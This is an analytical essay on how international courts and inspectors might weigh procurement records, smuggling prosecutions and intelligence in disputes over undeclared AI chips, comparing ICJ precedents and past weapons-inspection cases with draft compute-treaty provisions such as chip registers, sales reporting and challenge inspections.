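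Malaysia or Thailand could make a similar argument about chips. American agencies had the suppliers' files and still didn't stop 400 A100s from allegedly leaving for China through those two countries, so it is hard to insist that a Malaysian customs officer should have noticed them. China would find it harder to make this argument about servers that have been running for a year in a large data centre on its territory.

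To attribute the purchases themselves to a state, a claimant would turn to the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts treat most of these rules as binding custom. Four are especially relevant:

| Ground for attribution | Example | Evidence the claimant would need |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is an organ of the state | An army institute buys smuggled servers | A contract or delivery record that names the institute |
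| The state has delegated public authority to the buyer | A company that runs the official register of data centres leaves some out | The law that gave the company this task |
| The state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct | A ministry tells a trader to obtain 5,000 H200s abroad | The instruction, or testimony from someone who received it |
| The state later adopted the conduct as its own | After the purchase comes to light, the government takes over the servers and defends the deal as its own | An official decision or public statement |

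State ownership of a company isn't enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state, because international law generally treats the company as separate from its owner. Funding isn't enough either. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but it didn't attribute their abuses to the United States without proof of "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place. Paying half the cost of a data centre therefore doesn't by itself show that a provincial government told anyone to smuggle chips for it.

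Attribution is easier to prove when the buyers are officials. In *Armed Activities*, the Court found no Ugandan government policy of plundering Congo's resources. It still held Uganda responsible because Ugandan soldiers and officers had done the looting, and a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. If a Chinese army unit bought smuggled servers, the claimant therefore wouldn't need to show that anyone in Beijing had approved the purchase.

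Claimants often do better by accusing the state of failing to act. The ICJ held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the Srebrenica genocide but had failed to prevent it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar committed genocide and also broke its duty to prevent it by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. In a compute case, the claim could rest on the state's failure to report the chips or to make companies register them, regardless of who bought them.

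A failure to prevent and a failure to report need different evidence. A duty to prevent usually requires a state only to make reasonable efforts once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, so a state that inspected its data centres and missed a well-hidden one may have done enough. A duty to report every chip could be absolute, in which case an honest mistake would still be a breach.

### How the smuggling files would fare

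The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment contains the most useful guidance on foreign criminal proceedings, because the ICJ had to decide how much to rely on different parts of the Yugoslav tribunal's work. As a general rule, it gave no weight to the prosecutor's charges, since they were only one side's allegations. It gave "a certain weight" to guilty pleas and the agreed facts behind them, because the tribunal had to check that those facts supported the plea. It treated the tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive".

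By that standard, the ICJ would give more weight to Sun's guilty plea than to Liaw's indictment. But the Yugoslav tribunal was an international court, whereas the Manhattan court belongs to the state likely to bring the claim. The accused state would have had no chance to question Sun, and would point out that he was hoping for a shorter sentence. The claimant could call him as a witness in The Hague, but the ICJ can't force anyone to attend.

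The Myanmar judgment adds another way to weigh such evidence, by the standard of proof its collectors used. A UN fact-finding mission had worked to the relatively low standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Opinio Juris reports that Myanmar argued the judges could therefore place "no reliance" on the mission's findings. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court was somewhat cautious about the findings for this reason but considered the mission's methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

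If judges applied the same approach to chips, a place on the US Entity List would carry very little weight, since the Commerce Department can list a company because it poses a risk. An indictment would also carry little weight, because it requires only probable cause. A jury's verdict would deserve much more, but only on the facts that the charge required prosecutors to prove.

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ warned that many press reports may go back to one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source". It repeated the point in *Oil Platforms*, where the United States had relied on shipping publications that didn't say where their information came from. A claimant who submitted the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates as three confirmations of large-scale smuggling would be open to the same criticism, because the estimates share inputs. Judges would probably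 pay more attention to a Chinese university's tender for Nvidia chips. The ICJ has repeatedly given special weight to statements that go against the interests of the state making them, and a public tender comes close to being such a statement.

Secret intelligence is hard to use as evidence because the Court's statute requires each side to give the other a copy of every document it submits. An agency that photographed servers inside a military data centre would have to show the picture to the government that runs it, and might lose its source. It could submit a summary instead, but judges who can't see the original have little reason to trust one.

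The claimant could still use evidence it had obtained unlawfully. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain found the minefield by sweeping Albanian waters without permission. The judges held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but they still used the evidence from it. If a state hacked into a foreign data centre to copy its serial numbers, the court might likewise accept the evidence and rule that the hack was unlawful.

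### The accused state's replies

The accused state's best reply may be that the accuser controls most of the records. In the Gatekeeper case, the sales files came from an American supplier or its customers, and American agents wrote the sworn statements. The accused state can't search Lenovo's archive for other explanations. If the United States submitted 50 invoices that pointed to China, nobody outside could tell whether it had left out 200 more that pointed to Dubai.

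This reply also undermines an appeal to *Corfu Channel*. The judges were lenient with Britain about proof because Albania controlled the place where direct proof might be found. A state whose own companies sold the chips can prove the sale without such leniency, and should have to produce the invoices, bank transfers and delivery papers. It has a better claim to leniency about what happened once the chips crossed the accused state's border. In the Bosnian case, the Court was likewise less willing to help Bosnia obtain documents because Bosnia already had so many.

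The claimant could reduce suspicion that it had picked only favorable evidence by giving neutral experts a supplier's complete sales list for the period. The experts could draw 100 invoices at random and ask banks and carriers in other countries for the matching records. If all 100 matched, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the invoices on the list were false. The judges in *Corfu Channel* set a precedent for using outside experts when they chose naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to answer technical questions.

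An accused state could also attack the estimates. ChinaTalk's figure for chips smuggled in 2025 rose by 30% after a single indictment, and a defence lawyer would ask why judges should rely on such an unstable estimate. The lawyer might add that the United States itself licensed sales of H200s to China in 2026, so an H200 in Shanghai proves nothing without its serial number. Both points are fair, but they would do little to weaken a claim based on one identified, undeclared building full of working servers instead of the national total.

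The state would need to choose its explanation carefully and keep to it. In January 2026, Just Security's *Proving Genocide* noted that Myanmar had once argued that its actions might show an intent to deport the Rohingya, but now seemed likely to argue that it had been fighting terrorism. The article suggested that this change might prove decisive. The majority later rejected the counter-insurgency explanation, while the dissenters found displacement, among other explanations, reasonable. A government that first denies having any smuggled chips, and later claims to have included them in its declared total, would similarly make its better argument harder to believe.

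### What the Court can order

If the claimant won, the judges could declare that the respondent state had broken the treaty and order it to correct its declaration. They could also order compensation, though it is hard to say what one state loses when another hides a data centre. The judgment would be final and could not be appealed, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes about the Myanmar ruling.

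The ICJ cannot enforce its rulings, and a claimant can only ask the UN Security Council to act. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment, and China also has a veto. The Court gave Myanmar two years to report on restitution and compensation. Within a week, President Min Aung Hlaing said his government would not comply with parts of the ruling, according to Outlook India's *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?* (2026). Albania did not settle its debt to Britain from *Corfu Channel* until the 1990s.

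Delay may be an even bigger problem. The Gambia filed its case in November 2019, six months before Nvidia announced the A100, and waited seven years for the judgment. If a compute case took that long, the disputed chips would be obsolete by the end, and the state could have trained many models on them.

The Court can order binding provisional measures early in a case. In January 2020, about two months after The Gambia filed its case against Myanmar, the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to the alleged genocide. A claimant in a compute case could ask the Court to order the accused state to preserve customs files, electricity records and server logs. If the state ignored the order and the logs disappeared, the claimant would have a much stronger argument for an adverse inference.

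## How procurement evidence fared in earlier weapons disputes

Governments have already had to decide whether another state's purchases revealed a hidden weapons programme. Inspectors and diplomats, rather than judges, usually weighed the evidence. In Iraq, Libya and Syria, they used the kinds of record a compute case would need, including suppliers' sales files, end-user certificates and shipping papers. The records correctly indicated a hidden programme in Libya, in Iraq before 1995, and very probably in Syria. But in 2002, American officials misinterpreted a real Iraqi purchase, and the papers for another supposed purchase turned out to be forged.

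### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that Iraq complied. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons, only a research project with ten staff.

Much of the evidence against this claim concerned growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them to identify infections, but anthrax production also requires them. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes how inspectors identified a foreign supplier from the packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier told them which media it had sold and how much. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried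 in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance of the media and equipment Iraq had acquired.

The United Nations published the inspectors' findings in April 1995. In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, but diagnostic laboratories normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil quickly after opening. The shipment also didn't include the types that hospitals used most.

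Iraq called the order a one-off mistake made on behalf of its health ministry. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced documents for some of the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

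The inspectors also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which did not fit the story of a single mistake. The health ministry had gone on ordering its usual small packs. Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria. It had bought the fermenter for Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed factory, but the certificate named a different site.

The inspectors concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to make biological weapons, and UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) repeated this wording in June. The quantities were far too large to be explained by hospital use, but they did not show that anyone had grown anthrax.

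Iraq's admissions settled the matter. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how they came in stages. On 1 July 1995, Iraq acknowledged an offensive programme but denied putting any of its products into weapons. On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, left the country and soon received asylum in Jordan. On 17 August, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

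UNMOVIC writes that inspectors used the supplier's figures to press Iraq into disclosure. But Iraq had been offering since May to discuss the biological programme if the prospects for lifting sanctions improved, and it admitted to the filled weapons only after Kamel defected. The purchase records made Iraq's denials hard to believe, but the politics of sanctions and Kamel's defection probably determined when Iraq dropped them.

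Iraq knew that the inspectors had spoken to some of its suppliers, but not what they had learned, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. The inspectors would have lost this advantage at the International Court of Justice, where Iraq would have received a copy of every document before it had to answer.

### A balance that never closed

Even after the admissions, UNSCOM could not establish how much of the growth media Iraq had used. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains its last full accounting, gives these figures for the four main types, in kilograms:

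| Medium | Acquired, by Iraq's account | Used to make biological agents, by Iraq's account | Lost or wasted, by Iraq's account | UNSCOM's minimum still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 1,100 |

The amount of growth media unaccounted for had fallen from 17 tonnes to a minimum of about 2.2 tonnes, largely because Iraq now said it had used some 13 tonnes to make biological agents. Inspectors couldn't verify that figure because Iraq had calculated it from its own estimates of how much agent it had produced, and it had few production records. UNSCOM called the imported quantity the "only fixed point" in the calculation, but believed Iraq had left at least 600 kilograms out of that too.

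The peptone figures looked especially doubtful. Iraq said it had lost 705 kilograms, most of it stolen from a school where it was stored during the war. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had simply chosen a number that made its accounts balance. A former worker in the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of the supposedly lost peptone to make undeclared anthrax. This is only one person's account, but it fits UNSCOM's suspicion.

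The Security Council had required Iraq to account for everything. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or certify that it had complied. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information. A claimant in The Hague would normally bear the burden of proof itself, so it couldn't win just by showing that the other side's figures don't add up.

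Putting the burden of proof on Iraq helped the inspectors uncover the programme, but it also meant that Iraq had to account for weapons that no longer existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, often without keeping usable records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Governments that favoured war in 2003 treated the missing quantities as evidence of surviving weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no such stockpiles and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". A state that had scrapped 20,000 old AI chips without recording their serial numbers could also be unable to prove that they were gone.

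### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 and 2002, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. This broke UN sanctions, but the purpose of the tubes was disputed. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor, and some early designs used aluminium rotors.

The CIA's October 2002 public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* said Iraq's attempts to obtain aluminium tubes were "of significant concern". It said most intelligence specialists thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, though some thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

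Those who suspected a nuclear purpose pointed to the strong alloy, the secrecy and the fine manufacturing tolerances, which seemed unnecessary for a cheap rocket. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes matched the dimensions of a rocket that Iraq already made from the same alloy, and their walls were much too thick for a good rotor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, settled the question by visiting the rocket programme's factory, questioning its engineers and reading design files. Inspectors found that the engineers had repeatedly tightened the specifications while trying to improve the rocket, which explained the fine tolerances. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that experts had concluded the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq had said. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the Security Council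 meeting on 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges.

The case that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for a nuclear program relied too heavily on its secrecy. Sanctions also barred Iraq from buying such tubes for rockets, so it had a reason to hide the purchase either way. In other cases, procurement records correctly exposed a breach. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of trading companies between 1999 and 2002, and had used some of the items it bought in that period to build missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Inspectors could measure the missiles' range, but nobody could tell from an order form which of two plausible uses Iraq intended for the tubes.

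### The Niger papers

The United States also had documents about an alleged uranium deal. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, a memo of 11 March 2003, says a foreign government had supplied them. The documents suggested that, as of early 2001, Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of "pure uranium". Washington gave them to the IAEA in February 2003 and warned that it had doubts about them.

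Iraq denied any deal. It said one of its diplomats had visited Niger and other African countries in 1999, and that this trip might have prompted the reports.

IAEA staff compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. A letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and another cited the wrong constitution. Dawn reported that ElBaradei told the Security Council the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations "unfounded". *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) adds that independent experts had also examined the papers. Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute the conclusion.

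The forged Niger uranium documents contained mistakes that anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could find. A better forger might have avoided them, but the documents would still have had to match the records of the French-run companies that mined Niger's uranium and of whoever was to ship it. An invoice for 5,000 H200s needs the same kind of outside confirmation.

The IAEA's findings did not decide whether Iraq was invaded. On the Security Council, France and Russia wanted more inspections, while the United States and Britain argued that Iraq had failed to comply. The United States and Britain led an invasion on 20 March 2003 without a new resolution authorising it. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the information available before the war had indicated the tubes were for rockets.

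### Libya and the *BBC China*

A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology abroad. His associate B. S. A. Tahir, based in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to make centrifuge parts. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, the company sent four consignments to a Dubai trading firm between December 2002 and August 2003.

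On paper, this was an ordinary export of machined metal parts from Malaysia to Dubai. Scomi said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted that the company hadn't known their real purpose. Someone who had never seen a centrifuge would have had little idea what many of them were for.

American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for years. In October 2003 they learned that parts were travelling from Dubai to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Its owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts, some in boxes with Scomi's logo.

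The seizure proved that someone was sending Libya equipment for enriching uranium. It did not establish how many centrifuges Libya already had, whether any worked, or whether Libya had uranium to put in them. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then told inspectors that it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, received uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) and acquired drawings of a nuclear weapon. Inspectors found many casings and other parts but hardly any rotors for the model Libya had ordered, so it was much further from a working plant than the size of the order suggested.

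Libya also reported a container that searchers at Taranto had missed, even though they had good intelligence and the ship was in port. The container had stayed on the *BBC China* and reached Libya in March 2004.

Accounts differ on how far the seizure influenced Libya's decision. Libya had already approached Britain and the United States for talks in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and wanted an end to its isolation. The seizure probably made it harder for Libya to keep part of the programme secret during the talks.

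In March 2004 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found, without a vote, that Libya had broken its obligations. It praised Libya's cooperation and informed the Security Council without asking for penalties. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with Libya and South Africa, which both admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors, who accepted their declarations. If Libya had denied everything, it would have been much harder to base a finding on the procurement trail through Malaysia and Dubai.

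### Syria's destroyed building

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence, including photographs, to support its claim that the original building had been a nuclear reactor under construction with North Korean help. Syria said the original building was a non-nuclear military site. It allowed the IAEA to visit once, in June 2008.

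The agency considered three kinds of evidence:

- **Purchases.** Syria had tried to obtain pumping equipment, a large quantity of graphite, and barite, a mineral that can make concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said these were for water purification, steelmaking and hospital radiotherapy rooms.
- **Images.** The building's size and layout resembled those of a reactor, and pipes connected the site to the Euphrates. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a reactor of the suspected size.
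- **Samples.** Inspectors found particles of chemically processed natural uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles. The agency considered this unlikely because of the particles' shape and composition.

Each purchase had a plausible civilian use, so the orders alone would not have settled the question. But a reactor would explain the graphite, the shielding material, the pumps, the building's design and the uranium together, while Syria needed a separate explanation for each. The different kinds of evidence also came from different sources, so a mistake in a supplier's file could not account for the uranium in the soil.

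In May 2011 the IAEA assessed that a destroyed building in Syria had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor that the country should have declared. A court that demanded "fully conclusive" evidence might not have accepted that assessment. On 9 June the Board of Governors voted to find Syria in breach and report it to the Security Council. Seventeen members, slightly less than half the Board, voted in favour. Six voted against, including Russia and China, and 11 abstained. Russia and China argued that the building no longer threatened anyone because it had been destroyed. The Security Council took no action.

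The physical evidence long outlasted the building. In 2024 inspectors sampled three other places they suspected were linked to Dair Alzour, and in 2025 the IAEA reported processed uranium particles from one of them.

### A veto on record-gathering

The North Korean case shows that a state can also stop the collection of evidence. In 2009 the Security Council set up a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea. The panel gathered shipping data, company records and information from governments, and regularly published evidence of front companies and illegal transfers of oil between ships.

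The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions stayed in force. Russia argued that the sanctions had become outdated and the panel was biased towards the West. Other governments pointed out that the panel had been examining reports of North Korean weapons reaching Russia.

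In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team to continue the work. It can collect and publish much of the same evidence, but it isn't a UN body, and an accused government can easily dismiss the findings as coming from its opponents.

UNSCOM, a UN body, had faced a similar complaint. Governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries, and UNMOVIC writes that this created a "strong perception" of American influence. But UNSCOM could hardly have worked without those governments, because they supplied much of its procurement information. They shared the most sensitive parts only once they trusted the inspectors to keep them secret. A body that gathered records of chip sales would depend in the same way on the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

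### How chips compare with weapons materials

It would be much harder to infer a violation from the size of a chip order than from Iraq's purchases of growth media. Iraq bought at least 195 times what its hospitals needed in a year. A large economy's civilian demand for AI chips has no comparable ceiling, because companies can use almost any number for search, advertising or chatbots. Comparing orders with needs works better for a single buyer. Prosecutors say Company-1 in the Supermicro-linked case could neither store nor use all the servers it ordered, a mismatch much like Iraq's.

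Chip purchases may be easier to use as evidence than purchases of the aluminium tubes were, depending on a treaty's terms. If a state has to declare every chip, the accuser doesn't need to show what undeclared chips are for. If the treaty bans only certain kinds of AI training, there could be another dispute about purpose, as there was over the tubes, with one side calling a cluster a weapons project and the other a translation service.

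Chips also leave nothing like the uranium particles found in Syria. Once the servers are gone, a data hall may still have heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but these would not show which chips were there or how many. Investigators would need the chips themselves, or records such as maintenance logs.

Moving the servers is fairly easy too. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the servers for 5,000 chips weigh about 80 tonnes and would fit on a small convoy of lorries. Iraq did something similar with 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons. According to UNSCOM, it removed them from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived in 1991 and kept moving them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Unlike anthrax or a reactor, computing power can also be rented in another country, so a government may never need to hold the chips.

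AI chips have far fewer original suppliers than Iraq's weapons programmes had. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, along with about 80 foreign bank branches and dozens of shipping intermediaries. Only some of the suppliers' governments cooperated. For most of the chips in the smuggling cases, an investigator could start with the files of Nvidia and a few server makers.

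Chips' electronic serial numbers are an even bigger advantage, because inspectors who can read them avoid a problem UNSCOM had in Iraq. When UNSCOM destroyed Iraq's remaining growth media in 1996, many of the containers had already been opened and some had wrong or duplicate labels. Its estimate of the peptone it had destroyed ranged from 200 to 470 kilograms, depending on how it interpreted the labels.

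The nearest precedent for counting chips is the accounting for Iraq's imported missiles. UNMOVIC describes a foreign supplier's list of quantities and serial numbers as critical to establishing how many missiles Iraq had. Iraq still misled the inspectors by saying it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when UNSCOM later established that the number was 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making missile engines itself. A foreign supplier's list can't include missile engines or AI chips that a country makes itself.

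Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that states could manage such problems. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and argues that checking AI chips could become about as manageable if states first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing its owners' secrets. But Baker also finds that an earlier system, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. They would probably need similar help to find a hidden data centre, and would have less physical evidence to check once they got there.

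## Treaty rules that would give the records more weight

States negotiating a compute treaty can settle many arguments about evidence in advance by deciding which records companies must keep, who may see them, and what happens when a state can't account for a chip.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest treaty text so far. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would ban the largest AI training runs, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this today, but their rules on tracking chips could also be used in a milder treaty.

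### A register of chips

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to register every group of co-located or connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would have to give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval.

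If the register listed serial numbers, a state could no longer simply claim that a smuggled chip was already part of its declared total. The draft also requires states to keep all such groups of chips in declared buildings, so inspectors who found three H100 servers (24 chips) in an undeclared building would have proved a breach without estimating the state's total number of chips.

Scher and Thiergart think states could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. The first count is the hard part, because nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips that already exist. States may also worry that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

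A state could evade the register by leaving chips off it or by scattering them in groups too small to require registration. The draft forbids such splitting, but someone still has to find the chips. Hiding 1,000 H100s in groups of 16 would take 63 separate sites, which would be inconvenient for training a large model but manageable for a government.

### Reports from both ends of a sale

Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives IAEA nuclear inspectors wider access and information, states already send the agency quarterly reports on their exports of listed nuclear equipment. The reports list the type, quantity, date and intended place of use. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm what arrived.

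A chip treaty could use the same two-sided check, with serial numbers added. Suppose the United States reports sending 4,000 chips to Malaysia. Malaysia confirms receiving all 4,000 and reports sending 1,000 of them to a third country, which reports receiving none. The treaty body would then know which 1,000 chips to look for and that they disappeared between Malaysia and the third country, whereas American export filings alone would show only the shipment to Malaysia.

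Under the draft agreement, the technical body would track all sales of AI chips within and between member states, and would normally refuse sales to non-members. A rule that covered only exports would miss Nvidia's sales to a firm in San Jose and Huawei's sales to customers in China.

Suppliers would have to disclose their customers, though they could leave out prices. The system would also have to cover the small traders who resell chips, and they have the most to gain from staying out of it. If a trader in Johor sells 50 servers without reporting the sale, the register will still list the servers in Johor until somebody checks.

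### Keeping records and explaining gaps

A treaty could extend the five-year record-keeping rule in US export law to cover a chip's whole time in service and a few years afterward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists "recordkeeping and disclosure on request" among 28 ways to check that organisations have stopped forbidden AI research. Another is a regular statement of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A chip distributor could similarly have its sales, warehouse and finance staff each confirm the month's deliveries.

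Storing the files costs very little, but Baker and colleagues warn that an organisation can forge its financial documents, though whistleblower programmes make this harder. A treaty could also make it harder to backdate papers, which the Gatekeeper group allegedly planned to do. Each month, a company would send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The code reveals nothing about the customers, but if the company later produced a contract dated March, the treaty body could check whether it was among the March files. The check wouldn't show whether the contract had been false from the start.

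The draft agreement also requires a state that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Five days may be enough to say where 200 servers went, but probably not to recount a country's chips. When the IAEA can't resolve a discrepancy at a nuclear site, it may have the whole stock measured again, which is slow and expensive.

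A state could reply on time and say nothing useful. The treaty should therefore let the questioner ask for specific documents, such as the delivery receipt for a listed server, and treat a general denial as a failure to answer.

### Presumptions

A compute treaty could presume that a state holds a chip once a supplier's report and a separate delivery record both place the chip there. The state could rebut this presumption by showing that the chip had left or been destroyed. The draft agreement applies a similar rule to broken chips, which count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

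The draft also requires members to assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The accuser wouldn't have to prove what the developers intended, which would avoid a dispute like the one over what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide whether a government was behind a company's violation. A government can usually detect a violation on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors can. If it reports the company, the company is probably to blame, but silence may indicate that the government was complicit. The inference from silence, like the one in *Corfu Channel*, is much weaker for a few racks than for a large data centre.

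They also note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The World Trade Organization's rules on dumping (exporting goods at unfairly low prices) have a milder version, which lets investigators decide a case on the "facts available" if a company withholds information.

An accuser could abuse these rules by creating a false trail that ends in a rival's port. Requiring two records helps only if they are independent. A presumption should also cover only the chips in the records.

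### Inspections and who can block them

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspect site at another state's request. Under the draft agreement, a state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials from another member state can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it, which matters because servers are easy to move.

The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. A state that hid chips at 34 sites could keep at least 14 of them unvisited that year, even if the inspectors knew every address.

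A bigger weakness is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres. The draft's Executive Council, which would begin with only those two countries as members, must approve each inspection by consensus, and nothing in the draft's rules on voting or disputes removes an accused member's vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

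Even so, Scher reports that no state has ever used the convention's right to demand an inspection. One likely reason is that an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and may have revealed what its spies know. Scher suggests international search warrants as another approach, each approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. The judge would rule based on the evidence, and the host country couldn't withdraw its consent just because a warrant was inconvenient.

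### Fact-finders and secret sources

Someone has to compare the reports, follow up discrepancies and keep the files. A permanent technical body could do this without waiting for a dispute, and its staff would learn what ordinary bookkeeping errors look like. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that found standing expert commissions useful for clearing up ambiguities. The body's mandate should not need yearly renewal, since Russia closed the UN's North Korea panel by vetoing its renewal.

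The technical body in the draft agreement is less independent than this. The Executive Council appoints and can dismiss its head, the council's members pay its regular budget, and each of them can veto its decisions. In a dispute, the technical body can gather documents and recommend a solution, but the council decides whether there was a breach.

National intelligence agencies would supply many of the best leads, and they would want to know who else might see their material. The draft provides protection for confidential information and whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an American agency submitted a photograph from inside a Chinese data centre, the body would have to pass it to China.

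A treaty could instead let the body's staff examine such material in the agency's own offices and use it only to choose where to inspect. The inspectors' findings would then be the evidence, and the accused state could see all of it. The accuser would lose little by this if the tip was good, and a false tip, like the Niger papers, would lead to a wasted visit rather than a false verdict.

### What the proposals leave open

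The four proposals devote more attention to collecting evidence than to judging it.

| Proposal | Sources of evidence | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A chip register, sample inspections and location reports from chips | They leave enforcement out of scope |
| Baker and colleagues | States' declarations, which inspectors check by technical means and through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A list of increasingly severe responses, with no evidence threshold for each |
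| Scher and colleagues | A register, tracked sales, inspections and whistleblowers | A reply within five days, then a council decision, with no standard of proof for a breach |
| Scher | Warrants, interviews, record-keeping and whistleblowers | Uses the 2025 draft agreement as its framework |

The draft agreement mentions evidence in two places. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection, and "credible evidence" before a state takes what the draft calls protective action against a project to build superintelligence. Such action can include sabotage or a military strike. The draft makes this a last resort, but the council reviews it only afterward, so a government could bomb a data centre on evidence that no one had judged sufficient for a finding of breach.

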